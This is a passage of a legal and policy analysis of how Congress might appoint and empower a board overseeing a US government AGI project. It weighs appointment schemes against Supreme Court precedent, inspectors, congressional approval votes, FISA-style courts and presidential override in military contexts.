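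Congress could reduce these risks by letting a Senate-confirmed official adopt the board's shutdown orders immediately, so that the orders' validity would not depend on the members' appointments. It could also arrange for an early test case. The 1974 campaign finance law sent constitutional questions quickly to a federal appeals court, and the Supreme Court decided *Buckley* less than a year and a half after the law passed. A similar provision, with a delay before the board's approval powers took effect, might let the courts decide whether the appointments were valid before the board approved its first system. Congress could not waive the need for standing, but a company that had to apply to the board would probably have it.

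## Appointment schemes for a US AGI board, tested one by one

The main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 would give power over advanced AI to a cabinet secretary or an official who works for one. None would create a board over a government AGI project.

### What the bills provide

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI by early December 2026. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release.

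The July version of the third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the private organisations that assess developers. Only the Secretary could order a developer to stop training or using a model. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but would not need their agreement.

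*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the President nominates and the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. The post attributes this exception to a change of title. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), let the Secretary appoint the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. The FRONTIER Act gave similar work to a higher-ranking official but still let the Secretary make the appointment.

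That method is probably lawful, because a Secretary who appoints an officer can ordinarily dismiss that officer at will. But the bill's rulemaking section names only the Under Secretary and does not mention review by the Secretary. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the power to dismiss alone makes someone an inferior officer, so Congress would be wise to add a sentence letting the Secretary reverse the rules.

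The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, came closer to the idea of a government project. It would require the Energy Secretary to test advanced systems and develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill would not create a board or set a rule for who would oversee a nationalised project.

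Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The department would be Cabinet-level (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and its secretary would decide which systems count as advanced (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). All of this power would belong to one person, whom the President could dismiss at will.

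These bills mainly regulate companies. The FRONTIER Act and the draft before it exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Secretary probably could not use the FRONTIER Act to halt a government project.

Two other bills would create multi-member bodies. Senator Sanders proposed one of them, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. It would transfer half the shares of large AI companies to a public fund, and a seven-member commission would vote those shares and choose company directors. The President would have to pick each nominee from a congressional leader's list, and the Senate would confirm the commissioners. The bill would also protect them from dismissal without cause. Fortune (2026) described the plan on June 18, and *Trump v. Slaughter* made such protection very doubtful eleven days later.

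The other is the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act*, under which congressional leaders would appoint ten people to study AI's economic effects and recommend laws. The commission would have subpoena power and would expire after its final report, according to congress.wiki's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026). Because it would only investigate and recommend, *Buckley* allows the leaders to choose its members.

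### Seven ways to fill the seats

The table applies seven appointment schemes to the example board's four powers. "Orders" covers three of those powers: approving training runs and deployments, making rules, and shutting the project down. The other power is inspecting and reporting. The table assumes that the project is civilian and that, except in the fourth scheme, no executive official can overturn the board's orders.

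| Scheme | Lawful, doubtful or unlawful | Deciding authority | Who can remove members | Independence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three members each from the President, congressional leaders and judges | Orders: unlawful. Inspection: lawful for the leaders' members, doubtful for the judges' | *Buckley* bars the leaders from appointing officers; the Clause bars judges from appointing principal officers | The President, at will, if the members give orders | Almost none, since the board's orders could be void |
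| 2. Nine presidential nominees confirmed by the Senate, with advisory lists from Congress, the judiciary and scientific academies | Lawful for all four powers | The text of the Clause | The President, at will (*Slaughter*) | The Senate's vote, fixed voting thresholds and the embarrassment of ignoring a list |
| 3. The same, with binding lists | Orders: doubtful. Inspection: probably lawful | No ruling directly on point; *Myers* warned against "legislative designation" | The President, at will | As in scheme 2, and replacements must also come from the lists |
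| 4. A Senate-confirmed head over inferior officers | Lawful if the head controls the board; doubtful for technical members chosen by courts | *Edmond* and *Braidwood* on supervision; *Morrison* on courts | The head, for members the head appoints; unsettled for members chosen by courts | The head must overrule the board openly |
| 5. An inspectorate chosen by congressional leaders | Orders: unlawful. Inspection: lawful | *Buckley* | Whoever Congress names; the President's claim is weakest here | Strong protection for inspectors, but no power to stop anything |
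| 6. An interstate compact or private body | Orders to a federal project: probably unlawful. Inspection: probably lawful | The 1991 airports ruling and *Carter Coal*; a 1986 Ninth Circuit ruling points the other way | Governors, or the private body's own electors | Considerable, but mainly over matters that state law controls |
| 7. Scheme 2 for orders, paired with scheme 5 for inspection | Lawful if the two bodies stay separate | The text of the Clause and *Buckley* | The President for the board; whoever Congress names for the inspectors | Inspectors can keep reporting after a President dismisses the board |

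Even the President's three members in scheme 1 would need Senate confirmation, because the members of a board with the final word are principal officers. If the President appointed them without it, all nine appointments would be invalid.

Limiting the split board to inspection would not make the seats filled by judges valid either. The Appointments Clause lets courts appoint inferior officers, but people who only inspect are usually not officers. Congress would need some other basis for requiring judges to choose them, and Article III generally bars Congress from giving courts administrative work.

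### Binding lists are worth more after Slaughter

Binding lists followed by Senate confirmation are the hardest scheme in the table to judge. The President makes each nomination and the Senate confirms it, as the Clause requires. The dispute is over whether a President who must choose from someone else's list is really nominating.

Whether Congress may make the President nominate from a list probably depends on how long the list is and who writes it. The version in the Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is hard to defend. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats and the Speaker for three, with no minimum number of names, and the President would have 30 days to nominate someone from each list. The Speaker could therefore send a single name, leaving the President no choice. The Senate's vote would not fix this, because the Appointments Clause gives the power to nominate to the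 President alone.

The bill also gives the minority party less influence than the Puerto Rico scheme did, because minority leaders would submit no lists. If one party controlled both houses, its leaders would write all seven lists, although they would have to consult senior committee members from both parties on five of the seats. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

A list of ten names from the National Academy of Sciences would be easier to defend, since the President would have a real choice and Congress would not control the names. It would still give private people part of the power to nominate. The Justice Department objected on similar grounds in 2017 to a panel's list for the head of the Copyright Office. The academy would have to decide who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that expertise in AI's catastrophic risks is much less established than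 expertise in nuclear safety, and warns against treating machine-learning publications as proof of it. An academy that relied on publication records would produce a different board from one that looked to AI safety specialists.

Congress has more reason to want binding lists now that the President can dismiss members at will. If the lists are only advisory, he can fire five members and nominate five allies. Binding lists would force him to choose the replacements from the lists, and the majority in *Slaughter* would probably dislike them for that reason.

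The Senate could encourage the President to choose from the academy's list while leaving the President free to nominate anyone. It writes its own procedures, so it could promise a vote within 30 days to any nominee from the list and leave others to the ordinary process. A later Senate could drop the rule, however. Congress let listed candidates for Puerto Rico's board skip the Senate vote, but it could not do so here because members of the AGI board would be principal officers.

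If Congress did enact binding lists and a court rejected them, the court could strike out the list requirement and leave the members in office, because the President had nominated them and the Senate had confirmed them. A court could not save a split board this way, because its members would never have been validly appointed.

### What courts could choose on a supervised board

In scheme 4, a Senate-confirmed head could overrule the board, so its members could be inferior officers. A department head could clearly appoint them, but it is less clear whether judges could appoint any of them.

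Judges probably could not choose the members who assess AI systems, because that work is so far from what judges know. They might be able to choose a member with a more legal job, such as presiding over hearings, ruling on what evidence the project must hand over and making sure that both sides can speak. Judges do this work every day and can recognise someone who does it well. No court has considered such a seat, but it fits the reasoning in *Morrison* much better than a technical seat would. The President might still dismiss its holder, as the White House did with US attorneys whom judges had chosen in 2026.

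Congress would also have to decide when the board's orders take effect, because the head must have a real chance to reverse them. Congress could make approvals wait fourteen days for the head's review but let shutdown orders take effect at once, subject to the head's power to lift them. A court should find immediate shutdowns easier to accept than immediate approvals, because the head can usually restart a system but cannot undo what a dangerous one has already done.

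The FRONTIER Act would give this emergency power to the Commerce Secretary alone, who could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by renewable final orders of up to 90 days. If the Secretary hesitated, no subordinate could act first. A supervised board could at least stop the system and make the Secretary explain in writing why it should start again.

### Keeping the inspectors apart from the board

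Scheme 7 joins two lawful bodies, so its legal risk comes from the connection between them. Because the inspectors would be agents of Congress, they could not sit with the board, even as silent members, under the D.C. Circuit's 1993 ruling on the Federal Election Commission. The court's 1994 ruling on the Washington airports would also bar them from choosing which of the board's decisions to delay.

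The inspectors could still be guaranteed a chance to be heard. The statute might bar any training run until 30 days after the project gives them its safety case (the argument and evidence that the run is safe). The waiting period would end on schedule even if the inspectors had not finished their report, so they could not use delay to bargain. The board would then have to answer the report in writing. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a similar rule under which the Energy Department must respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations but may reject them.

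The inspectors could find it harder to get into the project than to publish a report about it. They would need security clearances, and a President could refuse these or withhold documents. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the President's control over secret information mainly to his role as Commander in Chief. Courts may not help the inspectors, since a federal trial judge dismissed a similar case in 2002 for lack of standing, after the Comptroller General sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy task force.

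Congress could respond by making the project's funding depend on the inspectors' access. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the board the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors, and a statute could give the same to the inspectors.

Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, who would work inside the executive branch. An inspector general could see classified material more easily but would also be easier to fire. President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025.

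Senate confirmation and the inspectors' reports would be most useful together after a President had dismissed members of the board. If too few members remained to approve another large training run, the President would have to ask the Senate to confirm more. Senators could read the inspectors' reports first and question each nominee about them. If the President's party controlled the Senate and trusted the project, the reports might change nothing.

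### Giving Congress a vote on the decision

Congress can also keep some decisions for itself. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

Congress could treat major steps in an AGI project the same way. A statute might forbid any training run above a certain amount of computing power unless Congress passed a resolution allowing it. This would satisfy *Chadha*, because both houses would vote and the resolution would go to the President.

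A rule that an action needs Congress's approval gives Congress much more power than an ordinary report-and-wait law. Under a report-and-wait law, the action goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution to stop it, which takes two-thirds of both houses if the President vetoes it. If the action needs approval, either house can block it by doing nothing. This would give Congress more control than three of nine board seats would, and the President could not get around it by dismissing anyone.

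The procedure would be slow. Opponents in the Senate could delay the resolution unless the statute guaranteed a prompt vote, and an urgent repair to a model might have to wait for Congress to return from a recess. Congress should therefore reserve the procedure for a few steps, such as the first run at a new scale or the first use of a model outside the project. It could also make the whole project's authority expire unless Congress renewed it, as the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would after seven years.

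Some decisions would be too secret for an open vote. Congress already requires the President to approve each covert operation by an intelligence agency in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees, or, in extraordinary circumstances, to only eight congressional leaders and committee members. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require the Commerce Secretary to send four congressional committees a copy of each emergency order within three days. After such notice, members of Congress can object, cut funding or call hearings, but the notice doesn't give them power to block the decision.

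### Judges who approve actions

Courts can also share in decisions, and surveillance law offers a model. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government usually needs a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The Chief Justice designates eleven federal trial judges to hear the applications. One judge reviews each application in secret, usually with nobody arguing against it, and must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General may start the wiretap at once but must apply to the court within seven days.

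Appeals courts have upheld this procedure, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In *Morrison*, the justices mentioned search warrants and wiretap applications as examples of work judges have long done outside ordinary lawsuits.

A surveillance judge applies a legal standard to facts about a particular target. A judge who had to decide whether a training run was safe enough would have no such standard, because the law does not define how much risk the country should accept. Judges would then be making the policy themselves, which is further from their normal work than choosing the people who make it. But Congress could give them narrower questions:

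- Has the project completed the tests that the statute requires, and has the board approved the run by the necessary number of votes?
- Would the proposed use direct the system at particular people, for instance by searching Americans' messages, and does the evidence justify that?
- Does the use have a purpose that the statute forbids, such as influencing a US election?

The second question is the closest to an ordinary warrant and would be the safest to give to a court. The first is also mostly a legal question, although a judge might need expert help to understand the tests.

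The court's refusal would have to be final unless a higher court reversed it. In the 1790s, judges objected to examining veterans' pension claims partly because the Secretary of War could set their findings aside. So Congress could not let the President or the board overrule an AI court.

Judges would be more independent under this arrangement than as board members, because the President can remove a judge from a board but cannot remove one from the bench for refusing an application.

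The surveillance court's record is less encouraging. It has approved the great majority of applications, partly because the government revises or withdraws weak ones. A judge who hears only one side depends on that side's account of the facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in some cases. An AI court should have such a lawyer in every case, and the inspectors could send the court their reports.

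A President might also bypass the court. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court orders. The Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorised the use of military force. It also argued that if the 1978 law forbade the programme, the law would unconstitutionally interfere with the President's powers as Commander in Chief. A trial judge held the programme unlawful in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the challengers could not show that the agency had intercepted their communications.

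### When the project is military

A President could make the same argument against an AGI board if the armed forces ran the project or used its models. The Commander in Chief power does not change who may appoint the members, so congressional leaders could not fill seats on a military board either. But that power could prevent even a lawfully appointed board from giving certain orders.

Congress creates the armed forces, makes rules to govern them and controls their funding. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep up production during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson explained in an influential concurrence that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. But Congress cannot direct a war itself. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866 that it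 may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns."

A board that approved training runs would mostly stay on the lawful side of that line, because Congress has always decided which weapons the government may develop. A board that had to approve each use of a model in combat would probably cross it. Shutdown orders are the hardest to classify. The President would have a weak case for restarting an experimental model that the board had shut down in a laboratory, but a strong case if the model was helping to defend American ships against missiles.

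In 1867 Congress tried to put someone between the President and the army. It required President Andrew Johnson to send his military orders through General Ulysses Grant, and barred him from removing Grant without the Senate's approval. Johnson signed the law because it was attached to the army's funding, but protested that it took away his functions as Commander in Chief. The courts never ruled on it. A board that could veto military operations would be in much the same position as Grant, and would probably fare worse in court, because the justices have just strengthened the President's control of his subordinates.

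The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a better precedent. It moved the atomic bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission of five members, whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. The commission ran the laboratories and factories, but it needed the President's consent at least once a year to make weapons, and the President could direct it to deliver them to the armed forces.

An AGI statute could divide the work in a similar way. The board would control training and research inside the project, and the President would decide on military uses of the models the board had approved. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something close to this, and would also let the President stop a training run without the board's agreement. That power would not create a conflict over military command, because the President would be restraining the project rather than overriding a refusal by the board.

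The division would be less clear for AGI than it was for bombs. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of a rival country could affect how much technical risk people accept. A single model might also both plan military operations and help train its successor, so the President could call its work military while the board could reasonably claim to control the training.

After *Slaughter*, a President who disagrees with the board can dismiss its members. He would need the Commander in Chief argument mainly if too few members remained to approve what he wanted under the voting rules. He might then order the project to proceed without approval and call the training run a military necessity. Few people would have standing to sue, and a court might be reluctant to intervene during a crisis.

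Congress could make such an order harder to carry out by forbidding the project to spend money on any run the board had not approved. Officials who authorised payments for an unapproved run would then be breaking the law. But Presidents have ignored such conditions too. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Defense Department had spent the money illegally, but nobody was prosecuted.

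A narrow exception might therefore protect the board better than an absolute rule. The statute could let the President override the board for fourteen days to meet a military emergency, if he signed a written explanation and sent it to congressional leaders and the inspectors. Courts would have less reason to strike down the board's powers, and the President would have to take personal responsibility for the override. But fourteen days might be long enough to finish a dangerous training run.
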